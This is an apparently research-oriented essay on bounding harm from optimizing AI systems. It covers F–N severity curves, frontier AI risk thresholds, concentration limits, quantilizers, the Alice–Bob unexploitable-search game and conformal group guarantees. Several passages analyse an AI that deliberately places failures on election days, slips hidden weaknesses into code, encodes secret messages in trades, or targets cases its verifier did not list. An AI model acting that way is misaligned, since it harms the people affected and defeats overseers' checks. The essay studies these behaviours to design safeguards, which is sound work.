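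The financial result carries over less well to harm outside finance, which usually has a maximum. Suppose the average outage over the worst 0.1% of days on the city's power grid may be at most 100,000 home-hours, and the worst possible outage leaves a million homes without power for 30 days, or 720 million home-hours. The limit allows such an outage at most once in 7.2 million days, or about 20,000 years. Making it rarer still would not allow a larger one, because it is already the worst possible. One city might accept this risk, but if the same AI ran the grids of 1,000 cities and used the whole allowance this way in each, one of them would suffer such an outage about every 20 years.

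The gain from a rare failure may also have a maximum. In a financial market, a promise to pay twice as much in a disaster sells for twice as much, so the seller can always earn more by promising a larger payout. An AI that runs a power grid might save money every day by keeping too little spare capacity, but it cannot save more than the spare capacity costs. Once it has saved that amount, it gains nothing by risking a larger blackout, so it would have no reason to seek or avoid the largest possible disaster.

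The result is most relevant to an AI that can borrow, trade options or sell guarantees, because its gains can then grow in proportion to the losses it risks. Such an AI could also create these opportunities in an ordinary job. If the AI that runs the power grid could sell other cities guarantees of emergency power, each guarantee would earn a fee on ordinary days but worsen the shortage on the rare day when every city needed power at once.

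## A separate probability limit for each level of severity

A designer who thinks large disasters are disproportionately bad can require them to be disproportionately rare by setting a permitted probability for every size of harm, rather than one permitted probability for a single harm threshold. On a graph, these limits form a severity curve. Safety engineers usually plot the number of deaths, N, against the frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least that many people, and call the result an F–N curve. According to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*, F–N charts are the most widely used criteria of this kind among authorities that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams.

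### From Farmer's line to F–N curves

The idea comes from nuclear power. In 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging reactors by how often they would have accidents of each size. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe the proposal in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. Farmer measured an accident's severity by how much radioactive iodine-131 it released, and drew a line showing the highest acceptable frequency for each amount. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the line had a slope of −1.5, so an accident that released 100 times as much iodine had to be 1,000 times rarer. Later British papers changed the slope to −1, so such an accident only had to be 100 times rarer.

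Farmer's line applied to each accident separately. He expected only a few accidents to come near it, but a reactor with 100 possible accidents of the same size, all just below the line, would have such an accident almost 100 times as often as the line seems to allow. A Canadian proposal from 1978 dealt with this by adding up the frequencies of all the accidents within each range of radiation doses. F–N curves combine more accidents still, because F(n) is the total frequency of all accidents that kill n or more people.

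G. H. Kinchin of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed limits on deaths in 1978 and 1979. He suggested that all of Britain's reactors together should be about as dangerous as meteorites. He assumed there would be 100 reactors and gave each one a hundredth of that risk. He drew a separate curve for delayed deaths, such as those from cancer, and allowed them to be 30 times as frequent as immediate ones.

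### Severity classes in aviation

Aviation uses a few classes of severity instead of a curve. Safety guidance for large aircraft classifies each failure condition, a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults, by its effects. Major conditions significantly reduce safety margins or make the crew's work much harder, and their probability may be at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a small number of people on board, and about 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic conditions. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) trace the 10⁻⁹ figure to 1988 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely.

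Like Farmer's line, these limits apply to each failure condition separately. An aircraft with 100 possible catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would experience one about once every 10 million flight hours.

The catastrophic class has no upper limit, so the crash of a small airliner and the crash of a large one count the same. This causes few problems in aviation, because the number of people on board usually limits how many people a crash kills. An AI system that can cause harm anywhere in the world has no comparable limit.

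### The mathematics of the curve

A common form of the severity curve, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, is:

F(n) = P(at least n deaths) ≤ C/nᵃ, for every n from 1 upward.

C is the permitted probability of an accident that kills at least one person over a stated period, such as a year. The exponent a determines how quickly the permitted probability falls as the number of deaths rises. On logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with slope −a, though engineers often leave out the minus sign and speak of a slope of 1 or 2.

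The curve also limits the expected number of deaths, because:

expected deaths = F(1) + F(2) + F(3) + …

An accident that kills three people contributes its probability to F(1), F(2) and F(3), so the sum of F(n) over all n is the expected number of deaths. If no accident can kill more than 8 billion people, this sum is at most C times the sum of 1/nᵃ from n = 1 to 8 billion. With C = 0.001, the upper bound is 0.023 deaths for a = 1, 0.0026 for Farmer's slope of 1.5, and 0.0016 for a = 2. A limit of 0.001 on the probability of any death, with no separate limits for higher death tolls, would allow up to 8 million expected deaths.

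The slope also determines how much accidents of each size contribute to the expected deaths. If a system is exactly on the curve at every size and a = 1, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people account for 72% of the expected deaths. If a = 2, they account for about 0.1%.

### An optimizer under a severity curve

In the five-scenario example, an optimizer with a permitted failure probability of 0.01 failed in D and E, where failure does 3,000 and 100,000 units of harm. Suppose the designer keeps that limit but lowers the permitted probability for harms above 500 units, the harm from failing in C. With a slope of 1, the permitted probability is 0.00167 for harm of at least 3,000 units and 0.00005 for harm of at least 100,000 units. With a slope of 2, these limits fall to 0.00028 and 0.00000025.

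| Limit | Share of C, D and E in which the optimizer fails | Expected gain | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(harm) ≤ 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 100% | 0.76 | 418 |
| With a slope of 1 above 500 units | 83%, 27%, 1.3% | 0.44 | 14.0 |
| With a slope of 2 above 500 units | 97%, 4.6%, 0.006% | 0.41 | 5.7 |

The optimizer still uses all the probability of harm that each limit allows. Unlike a single limit, however, separate limits give it a reason to prefer smaller failures, an effect called marginal deterrence. It behaves as if it lost 40 units of reward for causing any harm, another 20 if the harm reached 3,000 units, and another 40 if it reached 100,000.

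When the line has a slope of 1, frequency times deaths is the same at every point on it, as Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines*. Here that product is 500 × 0.01 = 5 units. But the optimizer can cause harm at several points on the line, so the total expected harm is more than 5 units. It does 5 units of expected harm in E, 4.9 in D and 4.2 in C. A designer who wants a total of at most 5 units still needs an expected-harm limit.

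A severity curve also doesn't restrict the choice between equally severe failures. In the power grid example, suppose the curve permits outages of 20,000 home-hours on one day in a thousand and has a slope of 1. An outage of 4 million home-hours may then occur on at most five days in a million, which rules out policy B. Policy C, which causes outages only on election days, meets the curve exactly as well as policy A does.

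### What the slope says about large disasters

TU Delft calls a slope of 1 risk-neutral and a slope of 2 risk-averse. With a slope of 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times rarer. The usual justification is that the public minds one accident that kills 1,000 people more than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

The Dutch criterion for chemical plants and other hazardous installations has C = 0.001 per year and a slope of 2. It therefore allows one installation to have an accident that kills at least ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 1,000 at most once in a billion years. Authorities may allow an installation to exceed the criterion if they give reasons, and they must also justify accepting a risk below it.

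British criteria usually have a slope of 1. For the transport of dangerous substances, Koessler and colleagues report that the Health and Safety Commission considered a yearly probability of 10⁻⁴ unacceptable for 1,000 deaths and 10⁻⁶ acceptable. Between these limits, British regulators expect operators to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The upper limit is 100,000 times as high as the Dutch one at 1,000 deaths and, if we extend it along its slope, 100 times as high at a single death. Some of this difference may arise because the British figures are for transport and the Dutch ones for a single installation. But regulators also differ widely in a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, where the acceptable yearly probability of 1,000 deaths ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹.

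#### Where a slope of 2 can come from

A slope of 2 doesn't have to come from a direct judgment about public feeling. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defenses proposed limiting the expected number of deaths per year in the whole country plus three standard deviations. Suppose there are 1,000 independent installations, each with a small yearly probability p of an accident that kills n people. The standard deviation of the national total is then about n√(1,000p). If three standard deviations may be at most 3 deaths, p can be at most 0.001/n², which is the Dutch line. (This leaves out the expected number of deaths, which is small when n is large.)

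The same calculation shows why C has to depend on the number of systems. With 10,000 independent installations, C would have to be 0.0001. Copies of one AI model may not be independent, because they can share a flaw. If 1,000 installations all failed together, the standard deviation would be about 1,000n√p, and C would have to be 0.000001 instead of 0.001. A severity curve for a single copy could therefore be far too lenient for the whole deployment.

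#### Asking nuclear safety professionals

Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, tried to find out which slope experts consider right. He asked colleagues at the French nuclear safety institute how much rarer a given accident would have to be for its risk to halve, or to fall to a third, a fifth or a tenth. Someone who considers risk to be probability times damage would say that halving the risk requires halving the probability, while someone who agrees with Farmer's slope of 1.5 would say that it requires cutting the probability to about a third.

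Of the 37 people who filled in the questionnaire, up to 30% gave risk-neutral answers throughout. The others' answers correspond to average slopes of about 1.7 to 1.8 for a severe accident and at least 2.5 for a major one comparable to Fukushima. This suggests that experts' aversion grows with the size of the accident, so a curve should become steeper toward the right. However, most respondents found the questions extremely difficult and felt they were taking a test. Many seem to have used a simple formula, such as repeating or squaring the number in the question. The survey is therefore weak evidence for any particular slope.

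#### Objections to severity curves

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such criteria are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. An example is easy to construct. Under a severity curve with C = 0.001 and a slope of 1, a system that kills exactly 100 people with a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 fails, because that probability is 10% too high. A second system that is exactly on the curve at every size up to 8 billion deaths passes, even though it causes 21 times as many expected deaths.

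Evans and Verlander would instead choose the system with the lowest expected disutility, meaning the average harm after weighting each accident by how bad it is. Armstrong and Brigo use a similar idea as a limit by capping a risk-averse penalty, and their cap implies a severity curve. If the average squared number of deaths is capped at 0.001, then by Markov's inequality F(n) is at most 0.001/n² for every n, so the system meets the Dutch line. But a system can meet the Dutch line and still exceed the cap. If it is exactly on the line up to 8 billion deaths, its average squared number of deaths is 0.045, which is 45 times the cap.

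The penalty cap is therefore stricter, and a small excess at one point does not make a system fail it. The curve's advantage is that people can check it one threshold at a time and see which size of accident breaks the limit.

### The weakness of a few steps

A regulator might set limits for only a few numbers of deaths instead of every possible number, but this can lose most of the protection. Suppose an accident that kills anyone may have a probability of at most 10⁻³, and one that kills 1,000 people or more a probability of at most 10⁻⁶. Both limits are on the curve with C = 0.001 and a slope of 1. But a system could meet both and still have a 10⁻⁶ probability of killing 8 billion people, which amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. All the smaller accidents that the limits allow add only about one more expected death.

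More thresholds help a great deal. All the limits in this table are on the same curve, and no accident can kill more than 8 billion people.

| Thresholds, in deaths | Most expected deaths allowed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8,000,000 |
| 1 and 1,000 | 8,001 |
| 1, 1,000 and 1 million | 10 |
| 1, 1,000, 1 million and 1 billion | 3.0 |
| Every power of ten up to 1 billion | 0.088 |
| Every whole number | 0.023 |

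The top step matters most because it has no upper end, so the severity gap within it is the same as under a plain probability limit. The problem is milder in the lower steps. In a step that covers 1 to 999 deaths, for example, killing 999 people uses no more of the allowance than killing one, so an AI that wanted to do harm would aim just below the next threshold. Widely spaced thresholds therefore allow more expected deaths, even when the top step contributes almost no harm.

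TU Delft notes that a limit line can also have a cut-off at some number of deaths. If the designer can show that an accident above the cut-off is impossible, for example because the system controls too little to cause one, the top step no longer adds to the expected deaths that the limit allows. With a cut-off at 10,000 deaths, the two thresholds given earlier would allow only about 1.01 expected deaths.

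Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Bowen, a British author, opposed a lower frequency limit for major disasters because it would be hard to prove that a facility met it. He preferred to keep the ordinary limit but require much greater confidence that the facility met it. He also worried that a stricter limit would divert money and attention from other needs. AI systems present the same difficulty, since nobody can check a probability of 10⁻¹² by observing failures. But greater confidence that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ does not change how much harm the limit allows. If the worst accident kills 8 billion people, a limit of 10⁻⁵ permits 80,000 expected deaths, even if the system is certain to meet it.

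### Severity in frontier AI thresholds

In 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues proposed that these thresholds state both the likelihood and the severity of harm. For example, a threshold might allow an AI system to add at most a certain number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A threshold can consist of one pair of likelihood and severity or several. Koessler and colleagues observe that regulators in other industries mostly use several pairs, at least for deaths.

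They do not think companies should make decisions by these limits alone, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and a company has an incentive to make its own estimates low. They suggest that a company first choose a risk threshold, then model how AI could lead to the harm, and so work out the level of capability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards. That level becomes a capability threshold, which the company can test more easily. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly advise developers to map the likelihood of intolerable outcomes to their levels of severity.

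#### What the companies have stated

Companies have hardly followed this advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. None of the companies expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion.

Some companies said how severe an unacceptable harm would be. OpenAI called harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company said what probability of such harm it would accept. NVIDIA's framework defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but does not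 use this definition to set a combined limit on likelihood and severity.

The companies set no limit on the probability of harm, whereas the guardrail proposals set one but do not grade severity. Even if xAI added a probability to its figures, it would have only one level of severity, with no upper bound.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the text of the frameworks, so a company may have more precise limits internally. Some frameworks have since changed. Anthropic, for example, published a new version of its policy in February 2026.

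#### Capability as a substitute

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain that companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. One such threshold might be the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. A model that reaches the threshold could cause harm, but the likelihood and severity of that harm also depend on who has access to the model and how well the targets can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues list how to tie acceptable risk to actual harm as an open problem.

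European rules largely let companies choose the form of a risk estimate. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in words or numbers. Its examples run from a single label such as "moderate" to a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. A full probability distribution of damage shows whether a system meets a severity curve, but the label "moderate" does not, because it could describe a frequent small harm or a rare enormous one.

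#### Thresholds based on expected harm

A newer proposal puts severity into the calculation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want companies to have common minimum thresholds that outsiders can check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they base these on expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × average harm per success.

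They do this once with AI and once without it, and add up the differences across all types of attack. They also include a factor for how the company releases the model, since anyone can modify a model with public weights and remove its safeguards.

As an invented example, suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $45 million, so AI adds $25 million a year. Now suppose AI also makes possible a new attack that would do $1 trillion of damage and has a one in 40,000 chance of succeeding each year. This also adds $25 million a year, so the two changes are equally serious under the formula.

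A severity curve would distinguish the two changes, because the first adds 25 incidents a year of $1 million each and the second adds one incident of $1 trillion every 40,000 years. To compare the total with a curve, an analyst would replace the average harm per success with the share of successes that do at least a given amount of damage, then add up the results over all types of attack. The sum would be the yearly frequency of incidents that do at least that much damage. This needs more information than an average does, but a rough estimate at a few sizes would be enough to reveal the trillion-dollar attack.

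Anterola and colleagues use the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act as one benchmark. The definition starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets a minimum severity but no numerical probability or higher levels of severity, so it could serve only as the first point on a curve.

Some of the numbers in their calculation are also poorly known. They take global damage from cybercrime to be about $500 billion a year, but the estimate they rely on has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Many of the other values, including the success probabilities and the effects of different ways to release a model, are illustrative. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to set any numerical threshold. A severity curve for biological harm would need even more evidence,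 particularly about the largest attacks, where the evidence is thinnest.

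## Preventing failures from being concentrated in chosen scenarios

Every limit on severity depends on estimates of severity, which are least reliable for the worst harms. A designer without good estimates can still restrict which scenarios the optimizer fails in. In the five-scenario example, the optimizer's choice of where to fail multiplied the expected harm by 98.

### A limit on concentration

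A concentration limit caps how far failures may be over-represented in any scenario. If the cap, k, is 10, a scenario that makes up 1% of cases may account for at most 10% of the failures. In the notation of the selection rule, x(s) is the fraction of the time that the policy fails when scenario s occurs, so the scenario's share of the failures is p(s)·x(s)/P(harm). The limit is:

p(s)·x(s)/P(harm) ≤ k·p(s), or equivalently x(s) ≤ k·P(harm), for every s.

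If failing in s does h(s) units of harm, then:

expected harm = Σ p(s)·h(s)·x(s) ≤ k·P(harm)·Σ p(s)·h(s).

Without the factor k, the right-hand side is the expected harm of a policy that has the same total probability of failure but fails equally often in every scenario. Expected harm is therefore at most k times the expected harm of that policy. This holds for any non-negative severities.

A designer who knows nothing about severity has to keep the failure rate at or below k·P(harm) in every scenario to guarantee that expected harm is at most k times that of evenly spread failures. If a policy failed more often than that in even one scenario, and failures turned out to do harm only there, the expected harm would exceed this bound.

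These are the results for the five scenarios, with a permitted failure probability of 0.01:

| Concentration limit | Expected gain | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 | 0.023 | 4.3 |
| k = 2 | 0.035 | 8.5 |
| k = 10 | 0.136 | 42 |
| k = 50 | 0.58 | 212 |
| None | 0.76 | 418 |

With k = 10, the optimizer uses half of its failure allowance by failing a tenth of the time in B, C, D and E, and uses the other half in A. It gains six times as much, and does ten times as much harm, as it would if its failures were spread evenly.

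A designer who knows the severities can achieve a larger gain by capping expected harm than by limiting concentration. A probability limit combined with an expected-harm cap of 5 units allowed a gain of 0.40. Keeping expected harm at 5 with a concentration limit requires a k of about 1.18, which allows a gain of only 0.025.

The limit helps against an AI that intends harm. In the example of a million decisions, k = 10 would limit such an AI to an average of at most 0.1 errors in the important decisions, and would reduce the maximum expected harm from 100 million units to about 100,000. On the city's power grid, policy C could no longer concentrate its outages on election days, since it could fail on at most 1% of those days. Policy B would still pass, even with k = 1, because its huge outages occur at random. The proof treats the harm from failing in a scenario as fixed, so an optimizer that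 can choose how badly to fail also needs a limit on severity.

The definition in terms of shares can rule out a policy that does less expected harm than one it allows. A policy that fails only in E, and only 1% of the time, does 4 units of expected harm, slightly less than evenly spread failures at the permitted rate, but it breaks the limit because all of its failures are in E. A designer can avoid this by capping x(s) at k·ε instead of k·P(harm). Expected harm is then at most k times that of evenly spread failures at the permitted rate.

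The limit must apply separately to every scenario the optimizer can tell apart, which is a harder problem. Suppose the verifier groups B, C, D and E together as unusual days, with a combined probability of 0.05. With k = 10, the limit allows the policy to fail on a tenth of those days. The optimizer then chooses a policy that fails every time in E and a sixth of the time in D, and the expected harm is 403, almost as much as without the limit.

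### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a similar bound for an AI's choice of actions, using a design called a quantilizer. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that the designers trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, each weighted by how likely the person is to take it. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q.

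For example, a program could draw 10,000 plans from a model of how human operators run the power grid, rank them by score and pick one of the best 100 at random. This program is approximately a q-quantilizer with q = 0.01. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a q-quantilizer selects any given action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, which is 100 times here. If the operators' plans cause a blackout one time in a million, the quantilizer's plans cause one at most one time in 10,000. The same factor applies to any cost that is never negative, including costs the designers never thought of. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy under this limit on cost.

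A simpler method has the same kind of bound. If a program draws n plans from the base distribution and uses the one with the highest score, it can choose a particular plan only if that plan is among the n, so the plan is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it is to come up in a single draw.

Under the concentration limit, the optimizer chooses its failures as a quantilizer would. With k = 10, the failures are a random draw from the tenth of cases where failing gains the most. With no concentration limit and ε = 0.01, they are drawn from the top hundredth, so the earlier optimizer was already a 0.01-quantilizer in its choice of failures. This is why it could do at most 100 times the harm that evenly spread failures would do.

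#### When the base distribution contains disasters

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap with a rotten one in it. A random apple is probably fine, but someone who searches as hard as possible for the best-looking one might end up choosing only among bad apples. The approach works only if few apples are rotten. Suppose one in 200 of the operators' plans saves money by using up the spare capacity, which risks a severe blackout. If these plans score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose one of them half the time, and a 0.005-quantilizer always would. The bound of 1/q would still hold, but it wouldn't prevent this. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where trusted distributions would come from.

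Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey's analysis helps to explain why. It divides an action's true value into the reward that the designers specified and an unspecified remainder, and assumes that the remainder is acceptable on average in human demonstrations. If the remainder cannot be large and positive, quantilizing gives the best guarantee of any strategy. If it can, large benefits in some demonstrations can offset large harms in others. For example, if half of the demonstrations have unspecified benefits of 1,000 and half have unspecified harms of 1,000, the average is zero and the demonstrations look acceptable, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half.

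Carey tested the method on three video games in which the stated score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the real aim was to stay up and move forward. Programs that maximized the score did poorly at the real task in all three games, and the quantilizers did better. But the quantilizers did substantially better than simple imitation of human players only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

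One of those two was pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that a quantilizer in practice has only samples from the base distribution and learns to imperfectly imitate the best of them. Data may be a serious constraint, since the best 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is fewer than four games.

#### Many decisions in a row

Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. If an AI quantilizes each of six decisions separately with q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of six choices a million times as likely as in the base distribution. This matters a great deal if the harm comes from the combination of choices, but not if harms add up, because the total is then still at most ten times that of the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once would make any sequence at most ten times as likely, but the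 AI would have to search through complete sequences.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a related method for reducing the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. The method keeps the output as close as possible to that of a more useful model, while limiting how far it may depart from a safe model. It divides the limit for the whole answer, K, among the tokens, so small departures cannot add up to more than K.

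However, K limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, and does not limit the largest increase. Suppose the safe model produces an output once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could produce it at most once in 100,000 times. A limit of K = 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, would allow it about one time in five, provided the other outputs changed little. This limit is therefore much weaker against an AI trying to cause one particular rare failure.

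### Choosing among equally good answers

An AI can also do harm through its choices among answers that all count as correct. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. The program can choose every trade itself without making either option more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. In 1,000 minutes, it can send a secret message of 1,000 bits.

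Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. Their main example is an AI that advises researchers on which experiments to run. Its advice might be sound each time but systematically leave out things the researchers have overlooked. Code raises the same concern, because there are many ways to write a working program and some make later attacks easier.

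A probability limit does not address this if the harm event is an incorrect answer, since the AI may never give one. In their debate safety case, Buhl and colleagues mention unexploitable search as a possible remedy. A research agenda from UK AISI, where they work, lists formally defining unexploitable search as an open problem.

#### The game between Alice and Bob

Pfau and Irving want to make the AI choose at random among good answers. They propose training it in a game between two players, Alice and Bob:

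1. Bob secretly chooses a classifier, a rule that labels some outputs "evil".
2. Alice answers the question without knowing the rule.
3. If the rule does not label her answer evil, she wins.
4. If it does, Bob wins if he can produce an answer that scores about as well and is not labeled evil. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If Alice favors a certain kind of answer, Bob can choose a rule that labels it evil and then offer another good answer. Her best defense is to vary her answers. If both players have unlimited computing power and the visible score has only two values, good and bad, then in equilibrium she chooses uniformly among all the high-scoring answers.

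Suppose 1,000 designs for the grid's control software score equally well, and ten of them contain a hidden weakness. An AI that wants the weakness can choose one of the ten every time, but in the equilibrium of the game it would choose one only 1% of the time. This is a concentration limit with k = 1 among the high-scoring answers, and it doesn't require anyone to know which designs contain the weakness or how much harm it could do.

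Pfau and Irving have a more modest aim. They assume that near every bad output there is a good one with a similar score, and conclude that at least half of Alice's outputs would be good. Allowing up to half to be bad would be terrible if a single bad decision could cause a disaster. The bound is more useful if the harm depends on many choices fitting together. If an attack required ten specific choices and the AI made each with an independent probability of one half, the attack would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts.

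#### Why simpler randomization may not work

Developers can already reward a model for varied output, but Pfau and Irving object that the model could earn this reward by renaming variables in its code while keeping the same hidden weakness. They suggest restricting Bob to rules that a short prompt can express. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so such changes wouldn't count in the game, which would depend mainly on differences that might matter.

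Another way to restrict the AI's choice of answers would be to accept only those that a random mathematical function maps to zero. But each extra binary digit in the function's output doubles the average number of answers the AI has to try. An AI might hide information in hundreds of lines of code, and blocking this could take thousands of digits, which would require far more tries than any computer could make.

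One strong objection to the proposal, from a commenter, is that if Bob's rules detect real wrongdoing, he can also choose their opposites, which label good behavior evil. The game might then push an AI that would otherwise behave well into behaving badly half the time. A respondent answers that most rules have nothing to do with safety, and that an AI could satisfy many harmful rules at once only by producing visibly bad work, but concedes that preventing harm almost completely would need a very strong assumption, which probably fails for backdoors in code.

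The same commenter would instead train the AI to stay close to how a person would continue its work. This resembles a quantilizer's base distribution and has a similar difficulty, because it requires people capable enough to do the work.

There is little evidence yet for any of these methods. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists testing them as a research question, and the institute knows of no earlier work on it. Pfau and Irving describe an experiment in which developers train a model to write code with vulnerabilities and then train it on the game. Pfau and Irving would be fairly confident that the game was useful if the rate of vulnerabilities quickly returned to normal.

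### Guarantees for every scenario

A concentration limit must hold in every scenario that the optimizer can distinguish, so someone has to check it in each one. Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in conformal prediction, a method that gives each prediction a range that contains the true value with a stated probability.

Suppose a doctor uses a model to predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. To get 90% ranges, a statistician measures the model's error for each of 99 earlier patients it was not trained on, and uses the 90th smallest error as the margin on either side of every prediction. If a new patient comes from the same population, the model's error for them is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are ranked, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin. This holds however bad the model is and whatever the population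 looks like.

But the guarantee is an average over patients. If one patient in ten has a condition that always makes the model badly wrong, the ranges can miss the true value for all of those patients and contain it for everyone else, and the average is still 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which ranges with a 95% guarantee always miss the true value for patients under 25. A range that misses the true value corresponds to a failure here, and the patient's characteristics correspond to the scenario. A 95% guarantee for each patient would correspond to a cap of 5% on failures in every scenario.

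#### The impossibility result

Barber and colleagues restate a known result that no useful method can guarantee this for every patient without assumptions about the population. If characteristics such as age and weight vary continuously, no earlier patient exactly matches the new one, so the data cannot rule out something unusual at that exact combination. A method with this guarantee would therefore have to give ranges of infinite average length.

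A weaker guarantee has to hold only for groups that make up at least a fraction δ of the population, but it must hold for every such group, however it is defined. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges fail for at most a fraction αδ of all patients. They then fail for at most a fraction α of any such group, even if every failure is in that group. To cover 95% of patients in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, this method needs ranges that cover 99.5% of patients overall.

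Barber and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the population, essentially no method can do better than this crude one. To keep the power grid's failure probability at 0.001 or below on every set of days that makes up a thousandth of the total, the crude method needs an overall failure probability of one in a million.

The theorem applies only to what data alone can establish. A verifier with a correct world model could still calculate the probability of failure separately for each scenario. The concentration limit would then depend heavily on the world model, since the theorem shows that a record of past performance cannot replace it.

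#### What guarantees for groups can achieve

The problem is easier if the designer names the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, a statistician can calculate the margin within each one. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues use the widest margin among all the sufficiently large groups that a patient belongs to. They prove that the resulting ranges can be close to the best of their kind if the collection of groups is simple enough relative to the amount of data.

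More recent methods handle overlapping groups more efficiently. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) describes BatchGCP, which learns an adjustment for each group by solving a single optimization problem. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports that, in simulations with four overlapping groups of complicated shapes, two newer methods had accurate coverage in every group, while the standard method did worse. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) gives a guarantee for each group when the data are in separate places, with a small loss of precision from compressing the data.

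Small groups remain difficult because the error in their coverage is less tightly bounded. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026), the bound is inversely proportional to the group's size, so it is ten times looser for a group a tenth as large. Very low failure probabilities are even harder because they require many more earlier cases from the group. With the basic method, a finite range needs at least nine such cases to fail at most one time in ten, 999 for one in a thousand, and 999,999 for one in a million.

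Guarantees for groups also protect only the groups that someone listed. Suppose elections always fall on a Tuesday, and the designer limits the probability of failure to 0.01 on each day of the week. Policy C then passes because it fails on only about 0.7% of Tuesdays. Accidental failures probably follow broad categories such as age or weather often enough for a list to catch many of them, but an AI that chooses its failures would look for a set of cases that nobody listed.

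### Who bears the failures

Sometimes the scenarios differ mainly in who gets hurt. In the trolley problem, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Writers on self-driving cars have often imagined a car facing such a choice in a single crash. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* objects that this focus distracts engineers from other design choices that matter far more morally.

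*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) discusses a statistical version of the problem that arises in ordinary driving. A car passing between a truck and a cyclist can move closer to the cyclist, which makes its passengers slightly safer and the cyclist slightly less safe. Over billions of passes, the car's position in the lane affects who dies, even though no single pass is a decision to kill anyone.

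Suppose human drivers in a country kill 1,500 car occupants and 500 cyclists a year, and a manufacturer can choose between two designs for a fleet that replaces them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Drivers | Occupants killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human drivers | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Design 1 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Design 2 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Both designs halve the number of deaths. As Bonnefon and colleagues report, the German ethics code for automated driving allows licensing only if a system promises "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". If this refers to total harm, both designs meet this condition, although design 2 kills 200 more cyclists than human drivers do. If each crash kills one person, a severity curve would not distinguish the designs either.

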